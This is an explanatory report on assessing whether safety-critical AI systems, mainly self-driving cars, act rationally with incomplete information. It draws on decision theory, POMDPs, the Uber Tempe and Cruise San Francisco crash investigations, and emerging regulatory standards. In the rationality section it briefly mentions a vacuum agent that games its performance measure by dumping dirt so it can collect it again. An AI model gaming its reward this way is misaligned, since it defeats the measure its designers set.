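# Assessing whether safety-critical AI systems act rationally under incomplete information

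## What acting rationally means when information is missing

A safety-critical AI system is one whose errors can injure or kill people. Examples include self-driving cars, diagnostic software, and collision-avoidance systems for aircraft and drones. Such a system nearly always has to act without all the relevant facts, so whether anyone gets hurt is not a reliable measure of how good its decision was. Assessing whether it acted rationally therefore means judging the decision against the information it could have had at the time. Regulators, accident investigators and auditors all have to make this judgment, and the theory they can use comes mostly from economics and AI research.

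For example, a car about to pass a parked van that may hide a child can keep its speed or slow down. Slowing down carries a loss of 1 unit for the delay. Hitting a child carries a loss of 2,000 units at full speed and 100 at reduced speed. The chance that a child steps out is 1 in 1,000. All these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The expected loss of an action is the average over everything that might happen, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

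| | Cost if no child | Cost if a child steps out | Expected cost at 1 in 1,000 | Expected cost at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Slow down | 1 | 101 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

If the chance that a child steps out is 1 in 1,000, the car should slow. The expected loss is 2,000*p* if the car keeps its speed and 1 + 100*p* if it slows, and the two are equal when the probability *p* is 1 in 1,900. On a quieter road, where the chance is 1 in 10,000, keeping speed is right. It is still right on the day a child steps out and the car hits the child at full speed, because the collision does not change the odds the car faced. Over 10,000 such passes, a car that always keeps its speed loses about 2,000 units, all in one collision, while a car that always slows loses about 10,100, nearly all from delay. On the busier road, a car that keeps its speed decides badly, even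 though nothing happens 999 times in 1,000.

Anyone who finds it unacceptable for the car not to slow down on the quieter road is probably objecting, reasonably, to the collision cost of 2,000. If both collision costs were ten times higher, the threshold would fall to 1 in 19,000, and the car should slow down on the quieter road too.

### Rationality and omniscience

The usual definition of rational action in AI comes from "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). It makes rationality depend on four things: the performance measure that defines success, the agent's prior knowledge of its environment, the actions open to it, and everything it has perceived so far. A rational agent takes the action it can expect to score best on the measure, given that knowledge and those perceptions. For the car, the measure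 is the set of costs, the prior knowledge is the 1 in 1,000 figure, the actions are keeping speed and slowing, and the perceptions are of a van with nothing visible behind it.

Acting rationally does not require omniscience. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was rational because such crossings nearly always succeed and the pedestrian had no way to foresee the door. Someone with a radar that detected the door would have fared better but would not have been more rational. Judging decisions only by their outcomes would be unfair, and it would also be impractical, because nobody can build a machine to a specification that demands whatever turns out best after the fact. This report's clairvoyant benchmark is set by an imagined agent that knows the true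 state of the world and how events will turn out. The benchmark is useful for comparison but not as a requirement.

Under this definition, missing information does not always excuse an agent's action. An agent that steps into a busy road without looking does not perceive the approaching truck, but Russell and Norvig argue that crossing blind is too risky given the information the agent does have, and that a rational agent would have looked first because looking improves its expected result. Similarly, the car's failure to perceive the child is no excuse if it could easily have moved away from the van to get a better view.

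The performance measure has to come from outside the agent, since an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. The measure is also easy to get wrong. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt, and maximises them by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. A measure for the chapter's automated taxi is harder to design, because safety, speed, comfort and profit conflict and someone must decide how to trade them off. A car can be perfectly rational relative to a measure that gives too little weight to children's safety.

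### Belief states

A system's information set is everything it had observed or been given by the moment it had to act. Its belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns, based on that information, to the possible states of the world. The standard mathematical setting for both is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully observe. A modeller defines a POMDP by listing the possible states of the world, the actions, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the rewards or penalties, the possible observations, and the probability of each observation in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

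*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses a robot in a row of four squares to show how a belief state changes. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival. The other squares look alike, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, but the robot stays where it is if a wall at either end blocks it. After the robot moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another eastward move without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot's location is now much less uncertain, even though it has seen only squares that look alike.

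The same arithmetic works for the van. On the quieter road, the probability of a child starts at 1 in 10,000. If a ball rolls out, which is 20 times as likely when a child is about to follow as when none is, the probability rises to about 1 in 500. That is well above the threshold, so the car should slow. If the camera recording shows the ball and the car kept its speed, an assessor can validly criticize the car's decision whether or not a child appeared.

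Kaelbling and colleagues considered acting on the most probable state of the world and judged it insufficient in general. In the van example, "no child" is the most probable state whenever the chance of a child is below one half, so a car that acted this way would pass almost every van at full speed. A POMDP also does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Slowing beside the van does both, since it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time.

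Working software can fall short at this stage, before it weighs the consequences of its actions. Papais et al. (2026), in *BeyondSight*, show a scene in which one vehicle completely hides another road user. SparseDrive, the comparison planner, drops the hidden road user once the direct evidence disappears and plans a path across that road user's actual course. BeyondSight keeps a hypothesis about the hidden road user and leaves more room. One hand-picked scene cannot show how often this difference matters, but SparseDrive's fault here is clear, because its belief state did not retain evidence it had already received. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) goes further by including possibly hidden road users in the planner's model alongside visible ones.

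*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) treats almost exactly the parked-van problem as a POMDP whose hidden state includes a yes-or-no variable for whether a pedestrian exists at all. As the car approaches and nobody appears, a naive update lowers the probability that somebody is there, even though the car still cannot see the hiding place. The paper's method blocks that decay until the view clears. The planner also tests its options against a small share of imagined pedestrians who surge forward, reverse or freeze, and it keeps these separate from the car's factual belief state. In simulation the car hit fewer pedestrians than cars with reactive, rule-based or trained controllers did, but the simulator was made for this one scenario, so the result does not carry over to driving in general. The imagined pedestrians make the planner more cautious than it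 would be if it only minimised expected loss, so an assessor who looks only at the factual belief state will not be able to explain why the car slowed.

### Limited time and computation

This section has so far ignored computing time. Two actions and one possible child require little of it, but a real street has many road users, each of whom may do several things, and the car has a fraction of a second to decide. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) also treats driving as a POMDP, and keeps the problem manageable by considering only nine manoeuvres (three paths, each with three sideways offsets) over the next eight seconds.

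The economist Herbert Simon named this predicament bounded rationality. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced the bounds to ignorance of some of the alternatives, uncertainty about outside events and inability to calculate consequences. He saw two ways to cope. An agent can find the best answer for a simplified world, as a planner with nine manoeuvres does, or a good enough answer for a more realistic one. Neither is better in general. He called settling for a good enough answer satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, searches through the alternatives and takes the first that reaches it.

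Satisficing reduces the computation a decision needs, but the result depends heavily on the aspiration level. Suppose the car at the busier road accepts any action with an expected cost below 2.5 and first considers keeping its speed. That action has an expected cost of 2.0, so the car accepts it and never considers slowing, which has an expected cost of 1.1. With a level of 1.5, it would have rejected keeping its speed and gone on to the better option. Simon added that people's aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, which may be sensible in business but would be alarming in a braking system.

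The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes normative standards, which are used to judge decisions, from prescriptive theories, which advise how to make them. Lowest expected cost can be the right standard for a decision even when "calculate the lowest expected cost exactly" is bad advice for a machine that has half a second to decide. The entry recounts a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone must bet on a remote digit of π. To follow expected utility theory fully, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

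Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, set out four notions of rationality that treat the cost of thinking differently.

Perfect rationality ignores the time that computing takes. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given its information. The car would have to follow the best informed policy, which is the rule with the highest expected utility among those that use only the available information, without any delay for computing. No real car can do this outside trivial settings.

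An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. A car that reached the decision "slow down" three seconds after passing the van would still meet this standard. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

Under metalevel rationality, the agent also chooses how much to think. The car would pick the best combination of deliberation and action for this particular van, perhaps a quick check followed by gentle braking. But choosing how to think also takes time, and can be harder than the original problem.

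Bounded optimality applies the standard of rationality to the program rather than to each action. The car should have the program with the best expected performance, among all those its computer can run, over the range of situations it will meet. In symbols, the optimal program *l* maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), where *M* is the machine, *E* the set of environments with their probabilities, and *V* the expected value of running *l* on *M* in *E*. Russell and Subramanian show the effect of time with three decision procedures, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds away, the optimal program runs the 5-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected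 value of 0.25, because an answer is available after the first 2 seconds.

Bounded optimality is the most realistic design goal of the four, but proving that a program has it is hard. Russell and Subramanian proved it for very simple agents. They also proposed a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would match any rival when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found that bounded optimality is often difficult to attain, and they found no definition of rationality that serves every purpose. The general idea of rational action is still fairly settled. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) describes it as making decisions that aim at the greatest success on partial and uncertain information, within the agent's resources.

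Bounded optimality takes the computer as given, and the textbook definition of rationality takes the sensors as given. Russell and Norvig say that a clock carried from California to Australia acts rationally in showing the wrong time, since it cannot perceive the move. A car with a cheap processor and a poor camera could be rational in the same sense and still be unfit for the road.

### Approval before use and inquiry after an event

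Whether a judge can question the equipment depends on when the judging happens. Before a system goes into use, the judge is whoever can keep it out. In Europe, an approval authority has to pass a new type of car. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, while the Food and Drug Administration reviews many diagnostic devices before they reach the market. At this stage there is no particular child or van to consider, so the judge assesses a program and its hardware across a whole range of situations, much as in the formula for bounded optimality. The judge can reject a weak camera, a slow computer or an indefensible weighting of outcomes.

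After a collision, accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, regulators who can demand a recall, and the courts judge the car's decision. They are judging one decision and know how it ended, which tends to distort their view of how foreseeable the outcome was. In the van case, they would have to establish what probability of a child the car's information supported, whether it was above 1 in 1,900, and what the car then did. If they found a shortfall, they would have to separate the part that better use of the information would have removed from the part that only better equipment or clairvoyance could have removed. A program can fail in this one case and still be the best its computer could run, in which case the fault may lie with whoever chose or approved the computer.

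## Establishing what the system knew and could have found out

Before investigators can judge a decision by the information behind it, they have to reconstruct that information. A crash usually involves several decisions, so they start by aligning all the recordings to one clock and listing the moments when the system could have acted differently, such as a first detection or a change of plan. When they assess each moment, they have to ignore any information that arrived later. Evaluators have mistakenly used later information outside road traffic too, for example when they scored a sepsis-warning model on data from after doctors had acted.

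For each moment, investigators then ask four questions in order.

| Question | Typical evidence | What a gap points to |
|---|---|---|
| What was there to be perceived? | A visit to the site in the same light, sight lines, other cameras | (the baseline for the rest) |
| What did the sensors record? | Raw camera, radar and lidar data | Sensing: something was in view but never reached the data |
| What did the software infer? | Labels, predicted paths, the stored map | Inference: the data contained it, and the software missed or misread it |
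| What could the system have learned by slowing, moving or waiting? | Calculations of what a better position or a few more seconds would have revealed | Failure to seek information |

If the software's inference was good enough and the car still did the wrong thing, the fault lies in the choice of action.

The information set includes whatever the sensors recorded, even if the software did not use it. Failure to detect a pedestrian is therefore a weak defence when a camera had her in view. An assessment needs to check separately whether the system's action fitted its belief state and whether that belief state fitted the data.

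### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A human operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the software inferred, so the case is unusually easy to work through.

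The car's video is a poor guide to what could be seen at the scene. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle at the site, under the same lighting. A colleague driving the crashed car towards her could see her from 637 feet. That driver was doing 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test shows what was visible, but not what a driver at 44 mph would have noticed. The NTSB also found a clear line of sight to the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact, although it accepted that an attentive driver might not have spotted her until the car left a curve 1.7 seconds later.

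The sensors worked. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The problem began when the software interpreted the data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
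| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

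Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It never labelled the woman crossing the road a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Although she was walking steadily, the software lost the record of her movement each time it changed her label.

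Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the car's action fitted its belief. It believed its lane was clear and kept its speed, except for the slight slowing in the table, which was for a planned right turn. An assessor who looked only at the speed could wrongly conclude that the car was reacting to her. The belief did not fit the data, because her recorded positions were getting steadily closer to the car's lane. SparseDrive, the planner in the previous section that dropped a hidden road user, had a similar fault, but this woman was in plain view.

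Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software that kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for jaywalking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the test itself, and the result can't be attributed to any one change because the new software included others. But if the result is right, the original data were good enough to recognise her in time, and the fault was in the software's inference.

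By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had placed the woman in the car's path, so misclassifying her as a bicycle no longer mattered much. The fault now lay in how Uber had designed the system to respond. In any emergency that called for very hard or abrupt braking, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began, and the car travelled about 60 feet before the second ended. By then, the braking the system was permitted to use could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

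Uber added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. That is a good reason to check an alarm, but the car can brake gently during the check.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. This does not settle whether the software decided well, since an attentive operator could have prevented the death even if the software's inference had been no better. Jaywalkers were foreseeable, because Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block, but Uber did not build this knowledge into the system.

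### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her some 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and filed the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, reanalysed the same evidence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and was more critical of the car's behaviour.

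The car pulled over because its software classified the collision as a side impact. The software located impacts using the object's tracked position just before contact. At that point the car's lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the track was wrong. A collision classified as frontal would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its stored map kept the software from recognising this. The software was therefore wrong about both where the impact occurred and which lane the car was in, and correcting either error would probably have kept the car where it was.

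Driving off at once followed Cruise's rule for side collisions, but it is hard to defend even given the software's belief about what had happened. Exponent also found that the software treated anything the car hit as a vulnerable road user unless it was a motor vehicle or other large object. The software had therefore inferred, in effect, that the side of the car had struck something that might be a person. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would not have continued without investigating.

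The belief did not fit the data either. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time she was under the car. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. At 3.8 seconds after impact, a front wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement, and 2 seconds later the mismatch between the wheels triggered a fault mode that stopped the car. Without the fault mode, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never linked the resistance to the pedestrian it had been tracking moments before.

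Waiting would have been the simplest way to find out more. The car started moving again 1.83 seconds after the impact, and Cruise's remote staff connected to its video and audio within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Waiting about 3 seconds longer would have let a person look at the scene. A stopped car blocks a lane and might cause another crash, but over a few seconds those risks are small compared with the risk of driving over someone. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have avoided the dragging entirely.

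It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each path with the car's own route but did not consider that the two might collide. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, and Koopman concludes that the car had enough time. But she landed in its lane at that same moment, so a car that waited until then would have had to respond instantly. A car that reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before impact, would have had about two seconds before it needed to brake. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even with such a reaction, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

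### How much a better view is worth

Whether a system should have looked before acting depends partly on the value of the information it would have gained. That value is the expected loss from the best action without the information, minus the expected loss from acting with it. Suppose the car approaching the parked van in the previous section can move sideways early enough to see whether a child is there. On the busier road, its best action without the view is to slow, with an expected loss of 1.1. With the view, it keeps its speed when nobody is there, at no loss, and slows in the 1 case in 1,000 when a child is about to step out, at a loss of 101. Its expected loss is then 0.101, so the view is worth about 1 unit. On the quieter road, the expected loss is 0.2 without the view and 0.01 with it, so the view is worth 0.19.

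On the quieter road, keeping speed was better than slowing, but if the penalty for moving sideways is only 0.05 units, moving sideways is better than either. A car that stayed in position and kept its speed would therefore have decided badly, even with perfect sensors and a correct estimate of the odds. If moving over revealed only 80 percent of the children, its value on the busier road would fall to about 0.62. A view would be worth nothing if it could not change what the car does next.

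Some planners change lanes to see more, while others accept the blocked view, or occlusion, and adjust their speed to it. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* works out everywhere a hidden, rule-abiding road user could be. It then picks the path that would be best if nobody emerged, choosing only from paths that leave it able to stop if somebody does. It also accounts for how much more it will see as it moves.

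The test was a simulated car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second, with its view ahead shrinking from 50 metres to 15. With braking of 5 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay, a car can stop within 15 metres only from about 11 metres per second or less. The researchers compared three versions of the planner, with and without a stationary vehicle behind the crest:

- The version that ignored hidden traffic kept close to its target speed of 15 metres per second and could not stop in time when the vehicle came into view.
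- A version with an added safety filter braked hard after about 2 seconds, whether or not anything was there. It stopped just in time for the vehicle, and sped up again sharply when the road was clear.
- The full planner slowed down early and smoothly, and also stopped in time.

The simulation was a narrow test, with only one crest and one lane. It also assumed that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, which the cars in Tempe and San Francisco both failed to do. The method is more relevant to cases like the Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which a child came out from behind a parked vehicle.

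Preparing for every possible hidden road user can leave a car unable to move. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, therefore let the designer set a tolerable probability of harm, ε. The planner simulates many approaches to the blocked view, braking hard whenever a pedestrian appears, and takes the share without a collision as its estimate of the probability of staying safe, Ψ. It then allows only actions that satisfy

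rate of change of Ψ ≥ −η(Ψ − (1 − ε)),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 1 percent, η is 0.5 and Ψ is 99.5 percent. The car has half a percentage point to spare and may give up at most half of that, a quarter of a point, per unit of time. If Ψ fell to 98.8 percent, the car would have to act so as to raise it.

An auditor can ask the maker for ε and dispute whether it is too high. The auditor should also ask how often the simulated pedestrians appear and how fast they move, because a mild assumption about either makes the same ε much less demanding. Wang and colleagues add that systems that learn to map sensor data straight to actions have trouble with hidden dangers, because the data contain no pedestrian to react to.

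### Gaps in the record

Both crash reconstructions relied on the companies under investigation. Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of the sensor recordings. The group behind the NTSB's automation report consisted of one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a technical adviser from Volvo. Exponent viewed Cruise's data in Cruise's software, with Cruise's engineers explaining it, and wrote that it could not guarantee that the material was accurate or complete. In the public version of Exponent's report, much of the account of how the car handled objects and collisions is blacked out. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the analysis, though none of this is evidence of tampering.

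The law may require a system to record much less than an assessor needs. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires a car to log events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. These records help establish whether a person or the system was driving. In the Tempe crash, such a log would not have recorded the changing labels. To answer the four questions, an assessor needs the raw sensor data, each label and predicted path, the versions of the map and software, and the rule that selected the action.

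Even the Tempe timeline has only one label for each moment, without probabilities. When the label switched from "vehicle" to "other", the software might have been nearly certain of each label or almost evenly split between them. An even split would have been a much stronger reason to slow down. Still, several label changes in a second or so are good evidence that the software should not have been certain.

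Learned systems are harder to interpret. Cruise's car used a neural network to predict how other road users would move. A log can record the paths such a network predicted, but not a readable reason for them. A system that goes directly from camera images to steering and braking may not produce a predicted path at all. Assessors then have to infer what the system was responding to from its behaviour, by replaying the scene with one thing changed. If they remove the ball that rolled out from behind the van and the car no longer slows, they know that it was responding to the ball. They still do not know whether it treated the ball as a sign of a child or just as an object in the road, so they cannot tell whether it would have slowed for other signs of a child, such as a voice or a scooter lying by the kerb.

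## Choosing the standard of conduct

Once investigators establish what information a system had, they have to decide what it should have done with that information. Their answer depends on the standard they use to judge its conduct. The table lists six possible standards, roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Standard | What an assessor needs to compute it | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant benchmark | The true state of the world and how events turned out | Injured people, since almost any avoidable harm counts as a failure |
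| Best informed policy | The information set, the probabilities it supports, the possible actions and their costs | Injured people, since a slow computer is no excuse |
| Bounded optimality | All of that, plus the best program the computer could have run | Manufacturers, especially those that fit weak computers |
| Best comparable system | A rival system and a way to run it in the same situation | The market leader, and the public as technology improves |
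| Competent and careful human | A description or model of such a driver | Manufacturers whose machines have faster reactions than people |
| Average human | Crash statistics for similar roads and conditions | Manufacturers, since the statistics include drunk and distracted drivers |

Only part of this order is fixed. The best informed policy can never beat the clairvoyant benchmark, and no program on a real computer can beat the best informed policy. Humans can perform anywhere below the clairvoyant benchmark, because they have different information and different brains.

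For example, suppose a car passes parked vans equally often on the busier and the quieter road of the earlier example. Its map and camera data are enough to tell the roads apart, but its computer can't do so in time, so the best program it can run treats all vans alike. Always slowing has an expected loss of 1.055 units per pass and always keeping speed has 1.1, so the program always slows. The best informed policy slows only on the busier road and loses 0.65. A clairvoyant car with the same two actions loses about 0.06. A local driver who knows the roads, slows on the busier one nine times in ten and keeps speed on the quieter one loses about 0.70, so the human standard here is much stricter than bounded optimality, which accepts the program's loss of 1.055.

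The clairvoyant benchmark is unsuitable as a standard of conduct for the reasons Russell and Norvig gave. A law could still make manufacturers pay for every injury, but that would distribute the costs without implying that the car had decided badly.

The best comparable system is an attractive standard because its performance proves that a better result was possible. But a rival might have to hand over its software for the comparison, and the first system of its kind has nothing to be compared with. Aviation partly avoids these problems by comparing the collision risk with an avoidance system to the risk without one.

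The average human is a poor standard for judging a single decision. Crash statistics combine sober and drunk drivers, so we can't use them to determine what an average driver would have done in a particular situation, such as passing a van.

### The United Nations rules

Road traffic law is converging on the competent and careful human as its standard of conduct. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News reported that the forum voted on identical rules twice, once under each of two international agreements. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement, whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition and is the one under which the United States, Canada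 and China voted.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object. The global technical regulation is less binding. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting such a regulation into its own law, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

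The rules require a system to be free from unreasonable risk and, "as a general concept", to have a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful ...". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, quotes this wording. The rules do not quantify this comparison, and according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft had no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for the conditions it will drive in.

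The draft also required that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that no driver can meet an absolute rule, because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles need time to stop. The rule's strictness depends on what "cause" means. If a car counts as causing every collision it could physically have prevented, the rule is close to the clairvoyant benchmark. If it counts as causing only those in which it drove badly, assessors still need a standard of good driving, and the rule adds little to the comparison with a human.

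A guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposed wording, which treats the human driver as a general comparator that favours no particular technology. Under this wording, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the comparator and how they allow for national differences. They can use a reference driver model, a list of expected behaviours or a combination, and none of these is presumed to be better. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles sent the full guidance to the World Forum's November 2026 session.

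This freedom makes sense while nobody has a proven method, but the choice can affect the result. Suppose a manufacturer's reference driver takes over only when a child appears from behind the van, at the car's current speed. That comparison tests the car's reactions and braking, but not whether the car should have slowed beforehand, which a list of behaviours would cover. An approval authority should therefore ask what the chosen method leaves out and whether the manufacturer chose it before seeing the results.

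### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. A system that mostly replaced drunk drivers could achieve the second aim but not the first, because it could make the roads safer while still driving worse than a careful person.

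The Law Commissions, which advised on the Act, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers.

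In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed setting the standard at careful and competent driving, although the Act allows a higher one. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. Trials in Britain will be too small to show whether a system meets such a target, and collision figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road.

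The draft has ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as predicting hazards, adapting to weather and taking care around the people most at risk. Under another principle, the human drivers used for comparison should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the rules. The department expects the behaviours to help in judging individual collisions as well as in authorising vehicles. But a principle that a car should respond to hazards "proactively" doesn't determine whether it should slow down for a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child is present. To decide that, an assessor still needs to know how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

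Members of the public also interpret "careful and competent" in different ways. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) drew on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Before the workshops, 38 percent thought the phrase was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles and 45 percent were unsure. Afterwards, 73 percent thought it was reasonable. During the workshops, the organisers showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving, and participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The rise therefore shows support for the organisers' explanation more than for the phrase itself. The sample was also too small and too local to represent the country.

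Participants put the standard at very different levels. One thought half of all drivers already met it, while others wanted it to mean the top 5 percent. The researchers recommended defining it as the level of "only the very best drivers", which is much higher than the department's description of it as better than average. Several participants suggested a driving instructor as the model. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar model, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This standard is easier to apply than a percentile because examiners already assess people against it.

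Participants discussing road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. If investigators assumed the same, the human standard would become almost as strict as the clairvoyant benchmark.

### The United States

US federal law has no general standard for how well an automated system must drive. Manufacturers certify their vehicles to federal safety standards, which must be objective. NHTSA can also order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The agency usually applies this test after vehicles are on the road, and it doesn't have to compare the system with a hypothetical human driver. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails in a significant number of vehicles in normal use.

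That idea suits a wheel better than a driving decision, because a broken wheel has plainly failed, while a car that hits a child may have driven well. But the cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so one event can reveal a fault in all of them. After the dragging in San Francisco, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars because the software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed put. Nobody needed to work out how often this would happen to conclude that the rule was unsafe.

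The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants the United States to keep the test of unreasonable risk and avoid comparisons with human drivers, because nobody can yet measure a competent and careful driver objectively. The objection is fair, but nobody has quantified "unreasonable" risk either. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, accepts the human comparison in principle, but asks NHTSA to specify how it would measure equivalence and to require independent checks on manufacturers' safety cases. In its survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 68 percent wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars.

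### Medicine and European product law

In England, under *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would have accepted the decision as proper. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), courts can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis. Two doctors can still make opposite decisions about the same patient and both meet the standard. Driving assessments could allow a similar range of decisions, since careful drivers do not all choose the same speed when passing a parked van.

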